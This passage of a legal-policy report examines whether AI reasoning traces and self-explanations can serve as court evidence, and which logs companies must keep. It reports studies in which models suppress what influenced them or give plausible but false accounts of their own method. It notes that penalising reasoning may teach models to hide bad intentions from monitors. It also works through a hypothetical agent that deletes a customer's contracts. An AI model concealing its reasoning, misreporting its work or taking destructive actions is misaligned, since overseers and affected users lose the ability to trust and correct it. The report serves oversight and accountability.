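Most users and courts will never see the raw text that these studies examined, and many will have only the final reply, which often omits information found in the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select one answer, so many may have left out the hint because they weren't asked for reasons.

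*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) estimates that someone who reads only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Access to the raw reasoning would help investigators with the first group but not the second.

OpenAI and Anthropic normally give outsiders at most a summary of a model's reasoning. Some services give less. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI shows the full reasoning in its console but gives software that connects to it only a cryptographic signature. An operator that runs its agent through such software might therefore have no readable reasoning in its logs, even though an engineer using the console could have read it.

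Suppose the raw reasoning in the storage case had been longer than two sentences:

> Account nearly full, should free space. 50 names, all drafts. Exactly 50, might be cut off? Could list again. One command removes the folder. Do that.

A summary might read, "I checked the folder, confirmed that it contained drafts, and removed it as requested." This covers the main steps reasonably well, but it omits the standing order and turns a doubt into a confirmation. The question about the cut-off list would matter most to the customer's lawyer, because it shows that the model had written down the risk before it deleted the contracts. A summary can also make hesitant or disordered reasoning look like a considered decision.

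The raw text may also need interpreting, since some models use words in ways that people find hard to follow. Davies and Bearman describe how OpenAI, in a report on a misbehaving agent, printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning. This is good practice if the original is there to check. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers regularly publish a legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A court could tell from a low score that it was relying heavily on the interpreter.

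How much a reader learns from a model's reasoning also depends on the reader and on what else they can see. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a study in which people or models tried to predict whether an answer was correct from a summary or a full trace of the reasoning. The usefulness of both varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether they could see the prompt. For example, the sentence "should free space" tells a reader little if they don't know that the system prompt ordered the model to free space.

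### What training does to the reasoning

Reasoning text is most useful as evidence if nobody trained the model to make it look good. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final results, regardless of what the reasoning contains. This method rewards reasoning only for helping the model reach the result, so the text can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its replies.

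That changes if the developer also rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. Suppose a developer penalised every trace that contained the words "skip the check". The model might learn to do the check, or it might keep skipping it and stop writing the words. An investigator who later found a trace without those words could not tell which had happened. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties pressure models to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour.

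Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressure can also be indirect. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the reply, so training the replies to sound agreeable may affect the reasoning too. Asking for short reasoning can also remove steps that an investigator would need. They decline to recommend showing raw reasoning to all users, because developers might then feel pressure to make it look safe to avoid legal and reputational trouble. Similarly, if lawyers routinely used raw reasoning against developers in court, developers would have a reason to train it to reveal less.

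The evidence on ordinary training is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 study of two large training runs that rewarded results found no material loss of monitorability. The company's November 2026 study found that such training, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. More control weakens the assumption that the reasoning is a by-product of the work, though it does not mean that the model uses that control to mislead. An investigator should ask the developer whether any part of training scored the reasoning and whether the system prompt gave instructions about how to write it.

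### Testing a stated reason

In Monday's two sentences, the model wrote that all the files seemed to be drafts and that removing the folder was simplest. The developer could test whether this reasoning influenced the deletion by running replays that start just after it, some with the text intact and some with those sentences removed. If the model deleted the folder about as often without them, they probably had little influence on the command. A model might respond oddly to edited text, though, so small differences would prove little.

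Davies and Bearman explain that no single test is enough. A planted hint can reveal when a model wrote its reasoning to justify a choice it had already made. Removing or changing parts of the reasoning shows whether the model depended on it, and rewording it shows whether the model relied on something other than its ordinary meaning. They found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of such tests.

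Researchers can also look inside the model. They can read its activations with a probe, or remove or suppress part of the activations to see whether the behaviour changes, which is called ablation. In tracing, they try to follow a calculation from one component to the next.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The description was plausible and that method also gives 95, so nobody could have found the mismatch by checking the sum. The model gave this account after it had answered, not in a chain of thought, but researchers could check a chain of thought against a trace in the same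 way.

Real decisions are much harder to trace than simple addition. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared internal checks with monitoring in three open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. When the models reasoned about security flaws in software, probes and ablations found relevant information inside them and evidence that this information affected their behaviour. But a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even when it was given the reference answer. By contrast, when the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism responsible.

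The stated reason may be false even if investigators find no cause inside the model. A successful probe also doesn't show that the written reasoning is informative. Internal checks require access to the model's parameters, which anyone can get for an open-weight model. For most commercial models, only the developer, who may be the defendant, has that access.

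## Could a court admit a model's account of itself?

Few customers could pay for tests of a model's internal workings, but the customer in the storage case already has a written explanation from the model. Suppose the model's answer on Tuesday was "I deleted the files because I misread the instruction." The customer's lawyer would want the jury to treat that sentence as a confession. The judge's decision would depend on what kind of evidence the sentence is, and no existing category fits it well.

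The lawyer could easily use the sentence to prove only that the agent produced those words, as with a chatbot's advice about a dose of medicine. But the customer wants to use it to prove what caused the deletion, so it matters whether the sentence is true.

### Why it is not testimony

A witness in a federal court must swear or affirm to tell the truth and, unless they are an expert, must have personal knowledge of what they describe. A model could generate the words of an oath, but nobody could prosecute it for perjury. A lawyer could type questions to it in the courtroom, but the replies would come from a new run and possibly a new version of the model. They might therefore reveal little about how the model came to write Tuesday's sentence.

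### Could it be the company's admission?

A party can use an opponent's out-of-court statements against them. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a company's statements include those its employees and agents make about their work, and those it authorises or adopts. If a human assistant at the storage company had deleted the folder and then emailed the same sentence, the customer could use the email against the company. The customer would not have to prove that the assistant was right about the cause, because courts do not require a party's admission to be reliable. The customer's lawyer would therefore much prefer to call the model's sentence an admission.

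However, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The customer could reply that the company gave the software the job of answering customers and should not be able to disown its answers. This is a good argument for admitting an automatic email that confirms a deletion, because an employee wrote the text in advance. It is weaker for a statement like "I misread the instruction", which no employee wrote and perhaps nobody at the company believed.

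The position changes if an employee endorses the sentence. If a support manager forwards it to the customer and adds, "This is what went wrong, and we are sorry," the company has probably adopted the explanation, and the manager has made a statement too. But if the same words appear on an account used for both company announcements and generated replies, as Grok's was, the customer would first have to show that an employee approved them.

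If the storage company adopts the sentence, that does not make it an admission by the developer that supplied the model. The company also cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce an answer that helps its own case, such as "The request did not say which files to keep", because the rule covers only an opponent's statements.

The customer's lawyer can seek an admission more directly by sending the company a written request, under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, to admit that the agent misread the instruction. The company must make a reasonable inquiry before it can answer that it does not know. An admission normally settles the point for that case, so the lawyer would no longer need the model's statement.

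### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers even if the chatbot's words are not an admission. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

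Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. In February 2024, the tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case would help the storage customer if the agent had falsely said that no backup existed and the customer had stopped looking for one. It gives much less support for using the agent's words as proof of why it deleted the folder. Moffatt used a screenshot to show what the chatbot had said, and did not need the reply to be true. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and its decisions do not bind courts.

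### Roth on machine testimony

If the sentence is neither testimony nor an admission, the closest category is machine output. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, as a person's statement does. Courts test a person's credibility mainly through the oath and cross-examination. Roth wanted equivalent safeguards designed for the ways machines go wrong, since their output can be false by design, unclear, or based on faulty analysis.

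All these faults could affect a model's statement that "I misread the instruction". The developer may have trained the model to accept blame politely. "Misread" could mean that the model overlooked part of the request, or that it understood the request but gave it too little weight. The model may also have inferred the wrong cause from the log.

Roth's proposed safeguards include pretrial access to the machine, ways to impeach its output, jury instructions and, in some cases, a requirement for corroboration. In the storage case, the company could impeach the model's account fairly easily by putting the customer's question to 20 fresh copies of the conversation and showing the jury any answers that gave a different cause. Roth also argues that a machine can be a "witness" against a criminal defendant under the Constitution, which would give the defendant a right to challenge it meaningfully.

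US courts have not generally adopted this approach. If an expert relies on a model, Rule 702 requires the expert to show that the method is reliable. If a layperson repeats what the model said, it is unclear which rule requires the same proof. The hearsay rule probably doesn't, as Furman notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, sees the same gap but calls the remedy "the Hearsay Solution" in the title of a forthcoming article. In the abstract, which Solum reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. By the same reasoning, none squarely prevents the customer from testifying that the agent blamed itself. A judge could still exclude the testimony as more misleading than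 useful, but would not have to.

One court has asked a model about its own reliability. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over the management of a trust in New York's Surrogate's Court, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember the prompt. According to a commentary in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the court gave Copilot a single prompt several times and got a different figure each time. The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and Copilot's answer was that experts should always verify them. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

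The varying figures were good evidence because anyone could repeat the test. Copilot's reply was much weaker evidence, since a yes would hardly have made the court trust the calculations more. *Weber* also concerned a tool's reliability, so it does not settle how a court should treat a model's explanation of its own actions.

### The first draft of Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying AI evidence since 2023, and its proposed Rule 707 went out for public comment in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the draft would have required a party offering "machine-generated evidence" without an expert to satisfy Rule 702's reliability tests, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

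The committee held two public hearings. Five witnesses testified at the first, on January 15, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) describes lawyers as sceptical. Roth testified at the second, on January 29. According to the draft minutes attached to Furman's report, the committee received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Of these, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee's agenda papers give a total of more than 70, perhaps because it includes late comments or comments on another rule published at the same time.

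On May 7, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It considered three redrafts, which differed mainly in when a party would need an expert. One always required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable. Another also required an expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the version in which a party would ordinarily need an expert but could sometimes rely on other proof.

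### What the redraft requires

The redraft refers to a product of artificial intelligence instead of "machine-generated evidence." It defines AI, in words from a federal statute, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. A language model fits that definition, so the rule would cover its explanations if they met the other conditions.

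The redraft sets out Rule 702's tests in full. The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party must also give reasonable notice so the other side has a fair chance to respond.

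The redraft exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps, an example given by the committee's reporter. Under the accompanying committee note, a written certificate that a computer record is authentic would not be enough. The note also advises judges to consider telling jurors that a machine's output can be wrong.

### Objections and replies

Most commenters found the original wording too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that "machine-generated evidence" would literally cover a computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In the storage case, Roth's phrase would cover the agent's explanation, which is a conclusion, but not the list of fifty file names. The committee chose "artificial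 intelligence", which excludes faxes and emails, but the Justice Department still objected that many tools commonly used in court combine AI with other technology.

The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative told the committee in May that litigants were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require one. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association had said in earlier written comments that litigants were already doing this, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence too. She distinguished a direct copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's analysis of who knew whom.

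The disagreement is partly about facts. Examples from defence lawyers are better evidence that the problem exists than that it is common. But parties could easily offer a model's account of itself without an expert, because anyone can ask a chatbot for one and print the answer.

Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without experts. Roth countered in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this." The redraft also addresses much of this criticism by normally requiring an expert.

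One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers for the January 15 hearing called Rule 702 "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and asked for standards written for machines. The committee's reporter replied that courts would then apply different tests to the same AI tool depending on whether an expert testified about it. That is a good reason to keep the standards the same, but Rule 702's phrase "principles and methods" still awkwardly describes how a model produces an explanation of its conduct.

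### Where the proposal stands

The committee planned to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practising lawyers at its next meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists for October 15, 2026, in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that campaigns on court rules, wrote in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the symposium was to consider whether Rule 707 and the deepfake rule were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

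It is unclear whether the committee made a formal decision there. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, for reasons including the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

Even if the project continues, courts will be without Rule 707 for years. The revised version would need another round of public comment, and the Standing Committee, which approves drafts for publication, next meets on January 5, 2027. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would take more than three years to come into effect.

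### Would the agent's sentence pass?

The redraft is not law, and a judge might apply it to the storage case differently than this report does. The first question is whether the rule would apply at all, since it covers only evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. A human assistant who testified "I misread the instruction" would be describing their own conduct, which does not require an expert. The customer's lawyer could therefore argue that Rule 707 does not cover the same statement from the agent.

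The company has the better argument. The model wrote its explanation on Tuesday from the text in its input, and a human who worked out the cause of a software failure from a log would normally have to qualify as an expert. The judge would need to understand this, but the redraft does not explain how to compare a model's account of itself with human testimony. If the judge accepted the customer's comparison, the rule would not cover the kind of AI output that sounds most like a confession.

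If the rule did apply, the customer's lawyer would have to meet each requirement:

| Requirement in the redraft | What the lawyer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Help to the jury | The sentence tells jurors something they could not learn from the transcript |
| Sufficient facts or data | Tuesday's input included the system prompt, the saved note, the file list and Monday's reasoning |
| Reliable principles and methods | This version of the model usually identifies the true cause when someone asks about its actions |
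| Reliable application | The question did not suggest an answer, and fresh copies of the conversation give the same cause |

The requirement for reliable methods would probably be the hardest to meet. The model's method was to generate a likely reply to the customer's question. In an article quoted in the committee's papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney (2025) write that an explanation of AI output must reasonably represent what the system did to produce it, and it is uncertain whether a model's account of itself does so.

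According to the committee note, an expert could also describe the system's training and use validation studies to show that it rarely makes mistakes, even if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The judge should consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. The published experiments on self-explanation mostly involve planted hints or altered activations, which are very different from an ordinary file deletion. Their results also would not support a claim of a low error rate.

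A more relevant test would recreate the deletion many times with known causes. Suppose an expert prepared 200 runs in which the agent deleted a folder, and used replays to establish that a different factor was decisive in each group of 50. The expert then asked the model why it had deleted the folder. These results are invented:

| Decisive factor | Runs | Model blamed a misreading | Model named the decisive factor |
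|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Standing order to free up space | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| File list cut off at fifty names | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Saved note about whole folders | 50 | 6 | 44 |

The model's account would have been correct in 146 of the 200 runs, or 73%. But it would have given a misreading as the cause in 100 runs and been correct in only 48 of those. The relevant error rate for the customer's sentence would therefore be 52%, not 27%. That rate would change if some causes were more common in practice than others, so the expert would also need to know how often each one leads to a deletion.

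On present evidence, a judge applying the redraft should probably exclude the sentence as proof of the cause. The customer could still use an expert's replays, which would show more directly whether removing the standing order or correcting the file list prevented the deletion, and would leave the expert little need for the model's explanation.

The result could still seem unfair, because the redraft makes no exception for a customer who uses AI output against the company that runs the system. Under the committee note, judges should consider whether the opponent has access to the system, which assumes that the party offering the output already does. In the storage case, the opposing company can test the agent whenever it likes, while the customer offering the output would have to obtain the right model version and the hidden instructions before proving anything about reliability.

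### Using the explanation as a lead

Investigators can follow up on the sentence without meeting any of these requirements. Except for the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to grand jury proceedings or to a judge's decision to issue a search warrant. At a formal hearing, a federal agency can generally receive any oral or documentary evidence, but it must base its decision on evidence that is reliable, probative and substantial. A regulator could therefore read the agent's explanation and order further tests, but should not base a penalty on the explanation alone.

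Suppose the agent had also written, "The list showed fifty files, all drafts." An engineer could check the listing tool and find that it never returns more than fifty names. The tool's code and the file system's log would then prove the fault, whether or not the agent had understood it. A wrong explanation can also be useful. If "I misread the instruction" prompts the engineer to retrieve everything the model received on Monday, the engineer will find the standing order to free up space.

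The engineer might accept the explanation and stop investigating. The company might then tell customers to word their requests more carefully but leave the fifty-name limit in place, and the agent could delete another customer's contracts the following week.

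## Which records must companies keep, and for how long?

An engineer who wants to check the agent's explanation needs Monday's records, but the storage company may have had no legal duty to keep them. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws encourage record-keeping less directly, by requiring companies to report incidents or by putting companies without records at a disadvantage in lawsuits.

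### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events that help people spot situations in which the system could become dangerous or change substantially, and monitor it once it is in use. Article 12 gives a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

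The provider of any other high-risk system has to work out which events are relevant. For a tool that ranks job applicants, these would probably include each application, score and error. Article 12 does not mention system prompts or chains of thought, so a provider could disagree with a regulator about whether to log them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Suppose the hiring tool recommends rejecting an applicant and a manager clicks "confirm". The log may show the click but not whether the manager opened the application. The paper's legal conclusion goes further than the wording of Article 12, which requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. But an investigator would need to know what the manager looked at even if the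 law doesn't require a record of it.

The Act gives separate retention duties to the provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Providers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*). Deployers have the same six-month minimum (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change these periods.

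Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the hiring tool runs on another company's model and receives only summaries of the model's reasoning, the tool's provider can keep only those summaries. The model's developer may have the original reasoning, but it is not the tool's provider, so Article 19 does not clearly require it to keep anything.

### Which systems are exempt, and until when?

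The high-risk list includes systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It also includes AI in certain regulated products. A general chatbot that helps with homework is not on the list, nor is an agent that tidies folders. If Adam Raine had lived in the EU and these rules had been in force, they would probably not have required OpenAI to log his conversations. The same model could come under the rules if a company built it into a hiring tool.

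The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

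Systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to describe changes as minor, and they may well dispute whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

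### Reporting and investigating an incident

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

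Providers may have to report harm that their AI systems cause indirectly. Under draft guidance that the European Commission published for comment in September 2025, a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis that led to harm even if the harm came through a doctor who acted on it, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

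After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule helps to protect replays. If a company fixed a faulty file-listing tool without saving the old version, nobody could test how the agent behaved with the fault. But the provider only has to give notice, and Article 73 does not expressly require it to keep a working copy of the unaltered system.

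The reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, including Article 73. The duty therefore probably applies to few systems, if any, so far.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that the Act considers a systemic risk, to document and report serious incidents. This duty can cover the developer of a general chatbot. It has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which a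 developer would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", and a developer could reconstruct much less if it had deleted the conversation.

The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to keep whatever data it considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. The power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it could include a developer's own general chatbot. It would not cover the storage company's agent, because that company rents its model from someone else. The AI Office can use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an order would not by itself give a bereaved family the conversation.

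### Product liability as a reason to keep records

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), may give companies a stronger reason to keep conversations than the AI Act does, although it doesn't require them to keep logs. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, and it counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Some commentary still gives the original date of 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026.

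Suppose a health chatbot launched in 2027 tells a user that a dangerous dose is safe, and the user falls ill. The user sues with a screenshot and a hospital record. If these make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as its copy of the chat. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective.

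The user would still have to prove the illness. If the defect is established and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. The company can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that the user never took the dose. It can also ask the court to order the user to disclose evidence, which might include an exported chat or a search history.

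A transcript may be too long or technical for a judge to follow, so the court can order the company to present evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the company may have to compile or classify the material rather than hand over documents as they are. The law firm advises companies to review how long they keep documents.

The disclosure duty covers only evidence at a company's disposal, which might encourage companies to delete logs quickly. A company that had deleted a chat under an ordinary 30-day policy could argue that it had withheld nothing. But a court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A missing log could make proof harder for the user and so help to meet the first condition.

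The company would then have to rebut the presumption without its best evidence. The log might have shown that the user cropped a warning out of the screenshot, or ignored repeated advice to call a doctor. The ignored advice could matter because a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A company therefore has good reason to keep its logs if it expects most of them to help its case, but it may still prefer to delete them early if it expects them to hurt its case.

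The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for this purpose. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the overall limit is usually ten years from when the product reached the market. If a user discovered an injury eight months after a chat, the company could already have deleted the log without breaching the AI Act's minimum.

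Failing to log can also count against the maker of a high-risk system. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under the Directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the hazard. Replacing the model behind an old chatbot might qualify. The developer would need a record of what changed to argue that it does not.

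Many people may not benefit immediately, because each EU country has to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had published draft laws and twelve that had not.

The Directive would probably not help the customer in the storage case. It covers the loss of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes, and the Harbour contracts seem to be business records. Someone who lost business files would have to rely on the contract with the storage company or on other national law. A customer who had lost family photographs would have a better claim under the Directive.

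### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and includes death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A single user's suicide after months of conversation would not obviously qualify.

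SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it has no retention rule for conversations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Like SB 53, it covers severe risks from the largest models, and a developer can report an incident under either law without keeping every conversation.

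California's SB 243 is more relevant to cases like *Raine*. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they made, without information that identifies users.

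An operator could produce that number by adding one to a counter each time the chatbot displayed a helpline. Like the totals in *Raine*, the counter would not show what the chatbot wrote next. SB 243 does not require the operator to keep the conversation itself, but it lets injured users sue, so an operator might keep logs to prove that it followed its procedure.

### The duty to preserve evidence

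In the United States, the duty most likely to save a conversation log is the legal hold, which is much older than these laws. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it. Courts can also order a company to preserve evidence, as one did when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge act when a company loses electronic records it should have preserved, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before presuming that the records were unfavourable to the company, telling the jury that it may or must presume this,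 or deciding the case against the company.

The EU's presumption for failing to disclose evidence does not require intent. But the American rule can apply to evidence that a company deleted before the lawsuit began, if the company already expected one.

In the storage case, the customer's complaint on Tuesday that the agent had destroyed contracts might trigger the duty to preserve records. A letter threatening to sue certainly should. The company would then have to suspend automatic deletion of the records from Monday's run, including the system prompt and tool results that the customer never saw. A chatbot developer may hear about a harm much later. If a family finds the conversations only months after a death, the developer could have deleted some of them before it had any reason to expect a claim.

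### What an investigation of an agent needs

A legal hold preserves only what a company has already recorded. Ezell and colleagues start instead from the causes an investigator might need to find. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes from an organisation's decisions to a mistake in the cockpit.

They look for three kinds of causes: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include scaffolding, the software that assembles the model's input and connects the model to tools. In the storage case, a cognitive error by the agent could have been failing to notice that the list had exactly fifty names, misunderstanding "old drafts", deciding to use a broad command instead of asking, or typing the wrong folder into a correct command.

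They want activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. They say the model's reasoning, its actions, and the accompanying times and identifiers can help reveal all three kinds of cause, while change logs help mainly with system factors and tool records with contextual ones. A company that kept only tool records could therefore find the faulty file list but might miss a change to the model.

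The table compares their main items with the duties the AI Act would impose if the storage agent were high-risk. It omits the product liability rules and the American duty to preserve evidence because neither requires a company to create any of these records.

| Record that Ezell and colleagues want kept | Would the AI Act require it? | What the storage investigation would lack without it |
|---|---|---|
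| User prompts and model replies | Probably, as relevant events | The exact request and what the agent told the customer |
| System prompt | Article 12 does not name it | The standing order to free up space |
| Model's reasoning | Article 12 does not name it; the company may hold only a summary | Any doubt the model wrote down about the file list |
| Scaffolding logs | Only if relevant to risk or monitoring | Proof that the software loaded the saved note into the model's input |
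| Tool calls and results | Probably, as relevant events | The delete command and the list of fifty names |
| Times and identifiers | Probably; a detailed minimum exists only for remote biometric identification | A way to match the run with the file system's own log |
| Model version and settings | Article 12 does not name the settings | A reliable replay |
| Change logs | Yes, in technical documentation that the provider keeps for ten years | Evidence that a recent update caused the fault |
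| Tool version and instructions | Partly, in technical documentation | The fifty-name limit |
| Tool's state before and after | Article 12 does not name it | A list of the files the customer lost |
| Data stored for personalisation | Article 12 does not name it | The note "prefers whole folders removed" |

A regulator could read Article 12 broadly enough to include several of the items it doesn't name, since a standing order that encourages deletion is plainly relevant to risk. But the company would have to recognise this when designing the log. It would be most likely to miss the state of the folder, because that is part of the file system, not the AI system.

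Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report include a redacted log, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools, and that the company keep the complete records for investigators who ask instead of publishing them all. Serious cases could justify access to the model itself. The researchers acknowledge that their recommendations depend on voluntary cooperation where no law requires the records.

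### How long companies keep records by default

The researchers recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs them. They also recommend a longer initial period when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases through a user's account.

OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, which fits the first part of that advice. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic also kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Like OpenAI, it offered zero data retention to approved customers.

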